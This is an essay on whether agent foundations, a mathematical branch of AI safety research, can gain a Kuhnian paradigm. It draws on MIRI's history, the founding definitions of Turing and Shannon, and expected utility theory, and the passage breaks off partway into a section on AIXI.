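# Can agent foundations become a paradigmatic field, and what would that take?

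## Agent foundations and what it means to lack a paradigm

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research in which people try to describe, mostly with mathematics, what an agent is and how its goals, beliefs and choices work. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something. A person is an agent, a chess program may be one, and people disagree about whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar is one. In a 2023 dialogue, the researcher Matt MacDermott pointed out that most accounts of how powerful AI might do great harm involve agents pursuing goals that people do not want them to pursue. MacDermott complained that existing mathematical frameworks for describing agents do little to explain or prevent this.

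One basic question is what it means to have a goal. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), by the independent researcher Alex Altair, approaches this question through optimisation, by which he means a process that steers a system into a small region of its possible states. A ball rolling down a hill fits that description, since it reaches the bottom from almost anywhere on the slope, but few people would say it wants to get there. Altair keeps a list of such test cases (a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution, humans, AI systems) and expects a good definition to settle whether each counts as optimisation. The practical benefit would be a way to inspect a trained AI system and tell whether it contains an optimiser and, if so, what it is optimising for.

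Another question is whether an AI that can rewrite its own code or design its successor would pass its goal on intact. It cannot check what a cleverer successor would do in every case, because an agent that could do that would already be as clever as the successor. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor, and researchers want to know what those reasons could be.

Altair also asks whether an agent can optimise strongly within limits. He compares optimisation to potential energy, which engineers know how to contain. If a comparable theory exists for optimisation, engineers could build a powerful system whose effects stay within its intended domain.

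In most sciences, experiments and prototypes would do much of this work. Altair starts with theory because people may get only one chance to build a very powerful AI safely, so they cannot count on learning from a prototype that fails. This need for a theory is not evidence that one is within reach.

### From one institute's list of problems to a field

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a research agenda with six supporting papers. The agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, is now titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its largest part covers four problems in what they called highly reliable agent designs. An agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how its environment behaves,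 and that environment includes the agent itself. It needs a decision theory, an account of what makes one choice better than another. It needs to handle logical uncertainty, which means knowing how confident to be in a mathematical claim it has not had time to prove or refute. The fourth problem, Vingean reflection, is about trusting a cleverer successor. Shorter parts deal with tolerating errors and specifying what the system should value.

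On its web page for the agenda, MIRI justified this abstraction by saying that nobody knew much about how highly capable AI systems would work, so basic concepts and theory were the most useful things to develop. MIRI added the words "agent foundations" to the title only in July 2016, to distinguish this agenda from a second one about machine learning systems. MIRI planned to spend about half of its researchers' time on the second agenda, according to its *New paper* (2016). The name therefore began as a label for one institute's list of problems, which is still its narrow sense.

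In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, restated the list in *Embedded Agency*. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world and made of the same parts. Most of the old problems follow from this. Garrabrant and Demski added subsystem alignment, the problem of an agent whose parts pursue goals that conflict with those of the whole.

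Garrabrant divides MIRI's work on agents into three eras, each named after a person: Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein's (2014 to 2016), and his own (from 2017). The staff changed almost completely between eras, but he thinks all three groups were after the same thing, and he attributes this to agency being a natural topic that different people arrive at independently. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, disagrees. He thinks the earlier work mostly aimed to design an AI with particular guarantees, and that a general understanding of agents was secondary. Garrabrant estimates an average of about four publicly visible researchers over a decade. A group that small, with nearly everyone replaced twice within four years, has little chance to build a tradition that newcomers learn from.

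The last of these teams broke up in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In the comments under MIRI's announcement, a person helping the researchers find a new home reported that they had not yet settled on a leadership or a common agenda. MIRI closed the team because of the time available more than the quality of its work. An employee giving a personal opinion in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

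By then the term "agent foundations" covered more than the institute's own work. In the 2023 dialogue, MacDermott, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel used it for conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment (the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). They said they meant something broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work, which drew on decision theory and logic. The posts collected on the Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page show how much broader. They include Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt by Alex Zhu to formalise competence at philosophy, and a piece on the running time of abstract string-processing machines. The question of whether a field can form is about this broader sense, because the institute has given up the programme that the narrower sense refers to.

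A drawback of the broad sense is that it covers several different kinds of work. Altair himself observes that some people in the field study what an ideal agent should do, others ask which systems count as agents, and others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. In 2025 he asked readers what kind of activity agent foundations is. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to him, concluded from the discussion that the question was not well settled.

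### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

Researchers in agent foundations often call their field pre-paradigmatic, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* lists helping to form the field's paradigm among the group's aims. These terms come from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who turned to the history and then the philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described a pattern that he thought most natural sciences follow.

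It begins with a period of competing schools. Before Newton, writers on optics disagreed about whether light was particles, a change in the medium between object and eye, or something the eye sends out. With no common body of belief to take for granted, each writer had "to build his field anew from its foundations" and was fairly free to choose which observations mattered. In their books, they argued with rival schools as much as they described nature. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that they made real discoveries, but their work did not accumulate.

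His fuller example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group of experimenters took attraction and friction as basic and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group could explain the effects it started from but had trouble with the rest. Because they thought of electricity as a fluid, the third group tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this success did more than any other argument to win the profession over to his theory, even though the theory never properly explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

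In the half-century after 1740, electricians found few new kinds of electrical phenomena. But by 1780 they had stopped arguing about first principles at the start of every book, and increasingly they wrote articles for one another on narrow problems. They did not need to agree on everything to do this. From 1759 some held that electricity was two fluids and others that it was one. Both sides eventually concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and they continued their work.

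Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm. It has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. He later called such a solved problem an exemplar, which newcomers learn from and later work imitates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and gives scientists a standard for judging the answers. The research that follows is normal science, which is puzzle-solving within an accepted paradigm. Eventually it runs into an anomaly, a case that the accepted theory should handle but doesn't. Scientists put most anomalies aside or explain them away. When an especially troublesome one undermines their everyday practice, or several accumulate, they may lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn calls a crisis. If they then adopt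 a rival paradigm, he calls it a revolution, popularly known as a paradigm shift.

The word "paradigm" was ambiguous from the start. James Conant, the Harvard president who had brought Kuhn into teaching the history of science, warned him before publication that critics might accuse him of using it as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Kindi quotes the letter in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, along with later complaints, including one from the philosopher Margaret Masterman, who in 1970 counted twenty-one uses of the term in Kuhn's book. Kuhn, who put her count at twenty-two, blamed most of the variety on loose style. In a postscript dated 1969, he reduced the uses to two. The wide sense covers everything that the members of a scientific community share, which he proposed to call a disciplinary matrix. It includes equations, favourite models and analogies, values such as accuracy and simplicity,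 and exemplars. The narrow sense covers only the exemplars, and Kuhn thought it the deeper idea.

Kuhn illustrated why with Newton's second law, $f = ma$. A student who can recite it cannot yet do much with it, because the law is a template. For a falling body it becomes $mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$, where $s$ is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length $l$ at angle $\theta$ it becomes $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$. For a gyroscope, the resemblance to $f = ma$ is hard to see. Students learn to find the right version by working through solved cases until a new situation looks like an old one. If Kuhn is right, researchers could agree on a definition of an agent and still lack a paradigm in the narrow sense, because they would have no shared solved problems from which to learn how to apply it.

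The book is less help on how a field gets its first paradigm. Kuhn gives the subject one early section and spends most of the rest on normal science and on shifts between paradigms. In the postscript he admitted that the passage to maturity deserved a fuller discussion. He now thought that even the competing schools of a field's early period have paradigms, and that a maturing field acquires a particular kind, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a really clever researcher of success.

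By that test, agent foundations looked immature when Altair described his working life in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He wrote that "Confusion is the norm" and that the basic objects of study are not understood. He declined to estimate how long any result would take, because an estimate "would feel like a lie". His main activity was deconfusion, meaning research that aims to produce a clearer concept rather than a prediction or a device. Dovetail similarly writes in *Deconfusion* that researchers have strong intuitions that certain mathematical objects should be definable, but have not yet managed to define them. Altair also remarks that every researcher has favourite tools. His are probability theory, the theory of computation and dynamical systems (the mathematics of how states change over time), but another researcher's could be quite different. Kuhn noticed a similar freedom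 among the early writers on optics.

Kuhn's scheme applies only partly to agent foundations. He meant the pattern of competing schools to describe the natural sciences, as a reading guide from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and he exempted mathematics because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), argues that the field is not really either science, where a theory has to fit observed phenomena, or mathematics, where theorems need only follow from axioms.

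Kuhn also came to think that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of people rather than to a subject, so anyone looking for a paradigm must first find the group. He thought a typical scientific community had perhaps a hundred members and that a revolution could happen in one with fewer than twenty-five. Small size alone would therefore not prevent agent foundations from having a paradigm. A more serious worry is that the people who now call their work agent foundations may form several communities, or none.

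### Three standards for having a paradigm

People mean at least three different things when they debate whether agent foundations can become paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* uses "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. It adds that they do agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. This seems at odds with the 2025 discussion, in which people could not agree on what the field is.

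Altair suggests a looser standard in a dialogue with Elizabeth, a writer with whom he was planning a study of how chaos theory got its paradigm. He says one could call a paradigm just a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. By this standard, branches of mathematics have paradigms too. He concedes that the sciences have a further check, successful prediction, and that without it, whether somebody has solved a problem feels more subjective.

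Elizabeth's own working definition of a paradigm is a single solution to problems people had thought unrelated. Newton's physics covered both falling apples and the moon's orbit. Plate tectonics explained both mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and let geologists use facts about one to predict facts about the other. Altair liked this as a description of how a first paradigm forms, rather than how one paradigm replaces another.

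The first two standards are less independent than they look. Altair says in *About this wiki* that he was writing all of Dovetail's wiki when it began, so both standards come from him. He stated the idea more strictly in one place than in the other.

Whether chemistry had a paradigm in the first half of the nineteenth century depends on the standard used. John Dalton's atomic theory had given chemists working tools, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions by weight. Kuhn points out that chemists could all base their work on these tools while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Chemistry had a paradigm by Altair's loose standard, because everyone accepted methods that worked. It did not meet Dovetail's standard, at least on a strict reading, because chemists had no agreed theory and disputed the existence of the most basic object in their subject.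 Elizabeth's standard was only partly met. She says that nothing in chemistry makes sense except in light of atoms and molecules, so the atomic theory was the unifying solution, but only some chemists believed it. Kuhn did not regard the dispute as a defect, because he thought that how much a community must agree on depends on what its members are trying to do.

The same thing can happen in arguments about agent foundations. One person might say the field has matured because its researchers share a mathematical toolkit, and another might say it has not, because they cannot agree on what an agent is. These two people might agree on all the facts and be using "paradigm" differently. Other disagreements are about the facts, or about what researchers should do next, and these divide the field into roughly five views.

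Some researchers expect one convincing definition to found the field, as Alan Turing's account of computation and Claude Shannon's account of information founded theirs. Others hold that agent foundations already has a paradigm, the expected utility maximiser (an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value), and that the field's open problems are known faults of that paradigm. A third group sees separate lines of work converging on the same concepts and expects a common theory to result. A fourth would like more agreement and focus but thinks a paradigm is the wrong goal. Sceptics doubt that theory will ever yield a paradigm without experiments that could prove it wrong.

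## The view that one good definition can found the field

In his dialogue with Elizabeth, Alex Altair says he expects the paradigm to arrive when someone publishes a framework and everyone reads it and reacts, "Oh yeah, they nailed it." He doesn't expect it to come from explaining or predicting a body of data. His models are Alan Turing's definition of computation (1936) and Claude Shannon's definition of information (1948). In his account, people already had each concept in mind, someone found the mathematics that fitted it, and a field then built on the result. He thinks he is in a similar position because he has a category in mind that he calls "agent" but no formal characterisation of it.

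He thinks this can work without new data because agents are substrate-independent. On this view, what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of, just as addition is the same operation on an abacus and on a silicon chip. A theorem about agents would then hold for both people and machines. In *Agent foundations* he adds that decades of living among agents have already given researchers the observations they need, but that they do not yet understand those observations. He grants that chemistry was different, because everyday experience leaves far too many possible theories of matter open. He also grants that some experience is necessary, and that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation because nothing in his life pointed him towards computing machines. But Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it if they had tried, without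 first inventing the transistor.

Substrate independence supports the argument less than it seems to. Traffic jams form in much the same way whatever the cars are made of, but engineers still have to measure them. Substrate independence would let researchers ignore the material, but they would still need to know which pattern in it to study, and Altair concedes that he isn't sure which. He also concedes to Elizabeth that people can feel their confusion lift even when their beliefs make no sense, so agreement among researchers that someone has found the right definition would be weak evidence on its own. The history of computation shows what else supported such agreement in that field.

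### How mathematicians agreed on what a computation is

Mathematicians in the early twentieth century had an informal idea of an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes it as a finite number of exact instructions that produce the right result in finitely many steps. A person could carry out an effective method, such as long multiplication, with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity.

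This informal understanding was good enough while people were inventing methods, because anyone could look at a proposed method and see that it was one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what they called the main problem of mathematical logic, now usually known as the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"). They wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable, and they expected to get one. Proving that no such method exists would require a definition of "effective method", because the proof would have to cover every method anybody could ever think of.

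One candidate definition already existed, the primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before starting them. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive but that a person could plainly calculate by rote. Because everyone agreed that the function was calculable, this one example ruled out the definition without an experiment. Mathematicians could therefore test a proposed definition against examples they agreed on, even before they had a good definition.

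In the 1930s Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, proposed defining the effectively calculable functions as the λ-definable ones, whose values a person can obtain by repeatedly substituting one string of symbols into another. Kurt Gödel thought this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested that it might be better to state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and see what followed. Gödel had his own candidate, a broadened notion of recursion from 1934, but he was not convinced that it covered every effectively calculable function either.

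Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the λ-definable functions and the recursive functions are the same. Church offered this in 1936 as evidence for his proposal, since two very different and natural definitions agreed. This evidence impressed people less than one might expect. Emil Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". According to Kleene, Gödel seems to have accepted the proposal only after he saw Turing's version.

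In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations, and Turing began by asking what such a person can do at any one moment. The clerk writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper and can tell apart only finitely many symbols. The clerk can take in at most $B$ squares at a glance and shift attention by at most $L$ squares, where $B$ and $L$ are fixed. What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Any complicated operation can be broken down into elementary steps that each change at most one symbol.

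He then described a machine with a paper tape in place of the sheet, a scanner that can read $B$ squares and move $L$ squares at a time, and a finite number of internal configurations in place of states of mind. The Turing machine is a simpler version that reads one square and moves one square at a time, and it can do the same work in more steps. If the list of the clerk's limitations is correct, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that the clerk can.

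Turing replaced the clerk's state of mind with a written note, with instructions for the current step and for writing the next note. A clerk who can stop and resume the work from such a note isn't relying on anything a machine would lack. This answers a sceptic who might object that a human state of mind is richer than an arrangement of levers and wheels.

Unlike Church's proposal, this gave readers an argument they could check line by line against their own experience of doing sums. Church wrote in a review that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion of computability "evident immediately". Gödel called Turing's version correct "beyond any doubt".

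Turing proved in the same paper that his computable functions coincide with Church's λ-definable ones, so nobody who switched definitions had to give up earlier results. He also showed that his machines can compute many numbers that people already regarded as computable, such as π and $e$. He used the machines to prove that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution, which Church had proved in a different way a few months earlier. In 1948 Turing reported that logicians agreed on the definition. Later attempts to define effective calculability, including several that look nothing like a Turing machine, have all produced the same class of functions.

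The logician Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1965 that these equivalence proofs do not exclude a systematic error, because definitions that agree may all be wrong. Turing's analysis of the clerk is the best answer to that worry. So the analysis was the main reason people were persuaded, and the equivalences made it easy for people with rival definitions to agree. This fits Altair's account fairly well.

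His version is less reliable on two other points. He wrote in *Agent foundations* that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, objected, and dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed the theory to attack the Entscheidungsproblem. The title of Turing's paper, which ends "with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem", supports them. The correction matters because the problem was already famous before Turing wrote his definition, and everyone could see whether the definition helped with it.

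The other point is whether Turing discovered something that exists in the world. Altair told Elizabeth that one can check directly how fast an apple falls, whereas an effective method is a useful idea that does not exist in the world. Elizabeth accepted the distinction, but a reader who commented on their dialogue found it "deeply suspect", because Turing machines also seem to model something that happens. Turing's argument supports the reader's view, because it rests on claims about what a person with a pencil can see, remember and write, and these could have been false. Mathematicians could check them without a laboratory because they had all spent years doing calculations.

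### How Shannon defined information

Shannon was an engineer and mathematician at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The message's meaning is irrelevant to this problem. A telephone line has to work for whatever the caller says, so the engineer cares only about the range of messages the caller might select.

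His colleague Ralph Hartley had suggested in 1928 that the natural measure of information is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and ten relays have $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations and store ten bits, which matches the intuition that ten relays store ten times as much as one. But this measure works only if all the messages are equally likely. In English the letter E is far more common than Q, so a telegraph code can save time by giving E a short signal.

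Shannon therefore looked for a measure $H$ of how uncertain an outcome is, given the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the possibilities. He asked three things of it:

1. $H$ should vary continuously with the probabilities, so that a tiny change in them never makes it jump.
2. If all $n$ possibilities are equally likely, $H$ should grow as $n$ grows.
3. If someone makes a choice in two stages, the total should be the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of what remains.

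For the third condition, take three possibilities with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them all at once. Or one can first toss a fair coin, stop if it lands heads, and if it lands tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final odds are the same, so the uncertainty should be too. The second choice happens only half the time and gets half the weight:

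$$H\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 H\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac13\right)$$

Shannon proved that only one kind of formula meets all three conditions:

$$H = -K \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

The positive constant $K$ only sets the unit, which is the bit when $K = 1$ and the logarithms are to base 2. Shannon called $H$ the entropy because the same expression appears in the physics of heat.

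A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the formula gives

$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.137 + 0.332 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

The coding theorems explain what 0.47 bits means, given that nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit. Suppose someone wants to record a long run of tosses in as few binary digits as possible. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes one digit per toss. A better way is to take the tosses in pairs, and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81% of the time and take only one digit, so the average is 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Shannon proved that with long enough blocks the average per toss can get as close to 0.47 as anyone likes, and that no code can average less.

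Shannon proved a similar but more surprising result for noisy lines. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and garbles one in a hundred. It delivers fewer than 990 bits a second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The entropy formula with probabilities of 99% and 1% puts this uncertainty at 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, so the line delivers 919. Simply counting the correct digits would give 500 bits a second even for a line whose output is pure chance, which delivers nothing. Shannon showed that every noisy line of this kind has a definite capacity, and that a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone wants at any rate below that capacity, but not above it. The useful rate therefore doesn't have to fall to zero as errors become rarer, as it would if the only remedy were to repeat everything more and more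 often.

Altair gives Shannon's axioms a good deal of the credit for convincing people, along with theorems that were clearly going to be useful. Shannon himself considered the theorems far more important. He wrote that the three axioms and the proof from them were "in no way necessary for the present theory", and that he included them mainly to make his definitions plausible. He thought the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications.

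Altair's claim that everyone who read the paper was "immediately deconfused" is also too strong. The mathematician Joseph Doob's review called it suggestive rather than mathematical, and added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable" (reprinted in the blog post *honorable mathematical intentions*, 2008). The definition still succeeded, because engineers could use it before all mathematicians were satisfied with it.

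Shannon's theory also did well by leaving out most of what people ordinarily mean by information. The mathematician Warren Weaver warns in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. This omission did not hurt telephone engineers, but a similar one could hurt agent foundations, because a definition of "agent" that was easy to work with might leave out whatever makes an agent dangerous.

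### What agent foundations has so far

Both successes started from an intuition that people shared. Mathematicians all agreed that Ackermann's function was calculable, so this one example could refute a definition that excluded it. Researchers in agent foundations agree about some cases, such as people, but disagree about others, such as bacteria. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair describes agents only approximately. An agent does "something like" maximising a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and has a rough equivalent of a world model and some sort of boundary that inputs and outputs cross. This may be enough to start from. Gödel said that nobody had perceived the concept of a mechanical procedure sharply before Turing. But "agent" may cover several concepts, in which case no single definition will satisfy everyone.

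The field does not yet have a convincing formal model. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion, Altair answered "Oh, no." In August 2025, after more than three years of work, he wrote that he still had no theory developed enough to support strong claims, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. Formal definitions of an agent do exist, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Altair finds AIXI useful for comparison but insufficient for his purposes.

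Equivalence proofs are of little use without an accepted model. Church, Turing and Post each had a finished definition, so it made sense to ask whether the definitions agreed. Information theory fits this pattern less well, because Shannon did not face many rival definitions. Hartley's measure is the special case of Shannon's in which all messages are equally likely. But the theorem that only one formula meets the three conditions served a similar purpose, because anyone who accepted the conditions could be sure that no competing formula would emerge.

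Turing and Shannon also proved theorems about their definitions in the same papers that introduced them. Agent foundations has plenty of questions for a definition to answer, such as when an AI can trust a successor cleverer than itself, or whether a powerful optimiser can stay within limits. But these questions are less precisely stated than the Entscheidungsproblem was. Hilbert and Ackermann had stated their problem precisely except for one term, "effective method", and once Turing defined that term, the problem could be settled by proof. Asking whether a successor will keep its predecessor's goal requires definitions of a goal, of an agent and of what it means to keep a goal, so a framework might define one of these well and still leave the question as open as before.

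This suggests amending Altair's picture to say that a founding definition should come with a solved problem that others can imitate, which is what Kuhn meant by a paradigm in the narrow sense. Turing and Shannon each published both together. Gödel could admire Turing's machine for its own sake, but a student could also learn from the paper how to prove a task impossible. Altair would probably not object, since he says in his agenda that a theory should also solve problems. The definition may matter less to later researchers than it did at first. *Paradigms for computation* observes that the fixed program has gradually fallen out of favour as the central object of computation, although the class of computable functions is the same as in 1936.

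### Whether Turing and Shannon are fair examples

Altair's two examples may be unrepresentative because both are successes. An anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* argued that people hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and never about the much larger amount that did not. The commenter suggested that the theory of computation might be "sort of a one-off" in how nicely it formalises. People also have intuitions about consciousness and about the right way to do philosophy, but no one has captured these in anything like a Turing machine. Anyone who says that agency resembles computation is assuming that agency is another of the rare successes.

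Gödel gave better evidence for this than the commenter did. In 1946 he remarked that Turing's computability was the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that does not depend on the formalism chosen. Logicians had been able to define provability and definability only relative to a particular language. These two are the closest relatives of computability, and some of the century's best logicians had worked on them with the same tools. If even these notions lacked absolute definitions, there is no strong reason to expect one for agency.

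But a concept doesn't have to be absolute to found a field. Shannon's measure of information depends on what one assumes about the source. He gave the example of a machine that prints the digits of π. Someone who knows what the machine is doing can predict every digit, so for them its entropy is zero. An engineer who ignores this and treats the digits as random will assign each one $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The theory works well once those assumptions are stated. Agency could be similar, so that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how an observer chooses to model it. Such a definition would be less absolute than the Turing machine's definition of computability, but it might still be enough to build on.

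A commenter called aysja defended Altair's approach by pointing out that most experiments are forgotten too, yet nobody concludes from this that experimental science is hopeless. A count of failures also leaves out how much the successes were worth. Aysja listed concepts that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, as well as the work of Turing and Shannon. If a few such ideas account for a large share of scientific progress, a small chance of another one could justify a lot of effort.

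The anonymous commenter replied that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them, and that a failed experiment at least rules something out. This is a fair description of Einstein and Schrödinger, but it fits Turing badly. Ackermann's function ruled out an inadequate definition of computation, and Ackermann found it by reasoning alone. Mathematicians can reject bad definitions this way if they agree on the test cases. Such agreement is weak in agent foundations, so the commenter's worry about theories that nothing can refute applies more to that field than to the logicians of the 1930s.

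Aysja's argument shows that a poor success rate is no reason to give up on conceptual work, but not that agency is a promising subject for it. That depends on whether agency has a compact theory at all. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, accepted that a theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, but thought it might equally resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results and have to observe or simulate the rest. His example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass. The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it mathematically from the way bodies distribute resources, but only after biologists had noticed the pattern in animals.

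## The view that the field already has a paradigm with known faults

Altair's hope for a founding definition assumes that agent foundations still lacks its basic theory. Some researchers doubt this. Cole Wyeth is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works on the mathematics of ideal agents. His *We are confused about agency* (2026) examines the title phrase, which he often hears from colleagues. He thinks people use it partly to show that they belong to the research culture that grew up around MIRI. They usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematical research is done.

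Wyeth asks who "we" are. He believes most people who use the phrase mean everyone, and says it would take serious scholarship to know that everyone is confused. He suspects the argument often relies on almost the opposite meaning, that the leading AI companies are too confused about agency to be trusted with superintelligence but the speaker isn't confused.

He also objects to the word "confused", because it suggests that people lack even the concepts needed to start talking about agency. He is about 65% confident that this is wrong. Statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all describe agents formally, and they share powerful tools such as probability theory. He finds it hard to call this state of knowledge pre-paradigmatic. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but also many different mechanisms, some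 more puzzling than others. He thinks researchers are still confused about specific questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

A commenter under Wyeth's post replied that Wyeth had misunderstood what people mean when they call themselves confused. According to the commenter, the field has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, and these people mean that it "contains a bunch of anomalies and limitations". The commenter thinks these suggest that a much better paradigm exists, and that researchers should use the clearest anomalies as clues to it. The commenter compares the situation to physics before Einstein. A physicist then could have said that many equations already used space and time to make accurate predictions, and that colleagues should work only on the confusions that affected their own problems. The commenter thinks this would have been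 a mistake, because the concepts of space and time themselves had to change.

How well this comparison works depends on what the existing theory of agents is and what kind of faults it has.

### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known argument for describing a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1940s book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $L \succsim M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$, and $pL + (1-p)N$ for a gamble that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. Textbooks now usually state four axioms:

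1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
3. Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $M$ and $pL + (1-p)N$.
4. Independence: $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$, for every $N$ and every $p$ above zero. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides makes no difference.

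The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome $x_i$ a number, such that

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $L$ and $M$. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

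Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Set $u(\text{coffee}) = 1$ and $u(\text{water}) = 0$. By continuity, some gamble between coffee and water is exactly as good to this person as tea. If that gamble has a 70% chance of coffee, then $u(\text{tea}) = 0.7$. A coin toss between tea and coffee is worth 0.85, so this person has to prefer it to an 80% chance of coffee with water otherwise, which is worth 0.8. If they have the opposite preference, they violate at least one axiom.

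The rule is about which acts an agent should choose. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, it does not require a person out for a walk to work out the consequences of every possible step. But an agent that always chose correctly would need extraordinary abilities, so *Decision Theory FAQ* describes the subject of normative decision theory as an ideal agent with infinite computing power. Critics also treat the rule as the standard view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against an approach to alignment and lists the rule as one of that approach's four theses.

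Expected utility theory is too easy to satisfy in one respect. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how to describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So unless someone restricts what may count as an outcome, no observed behaviour can contradict the theory. Newton's theory of gravity had an anomaly in the usual sense, because Mercury's orbit did not quite match its predictions. The anomalies of expected utility theory are instead mostly cases where it gives an agent bad guidance, or guidance that no real agent could follow.

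### AIXI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. A complete theory of an ideal agent also has to explain where its probabilities come from, and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in 2000 with AIXI. At each step $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. If the last step is $m$, AIXI chooses

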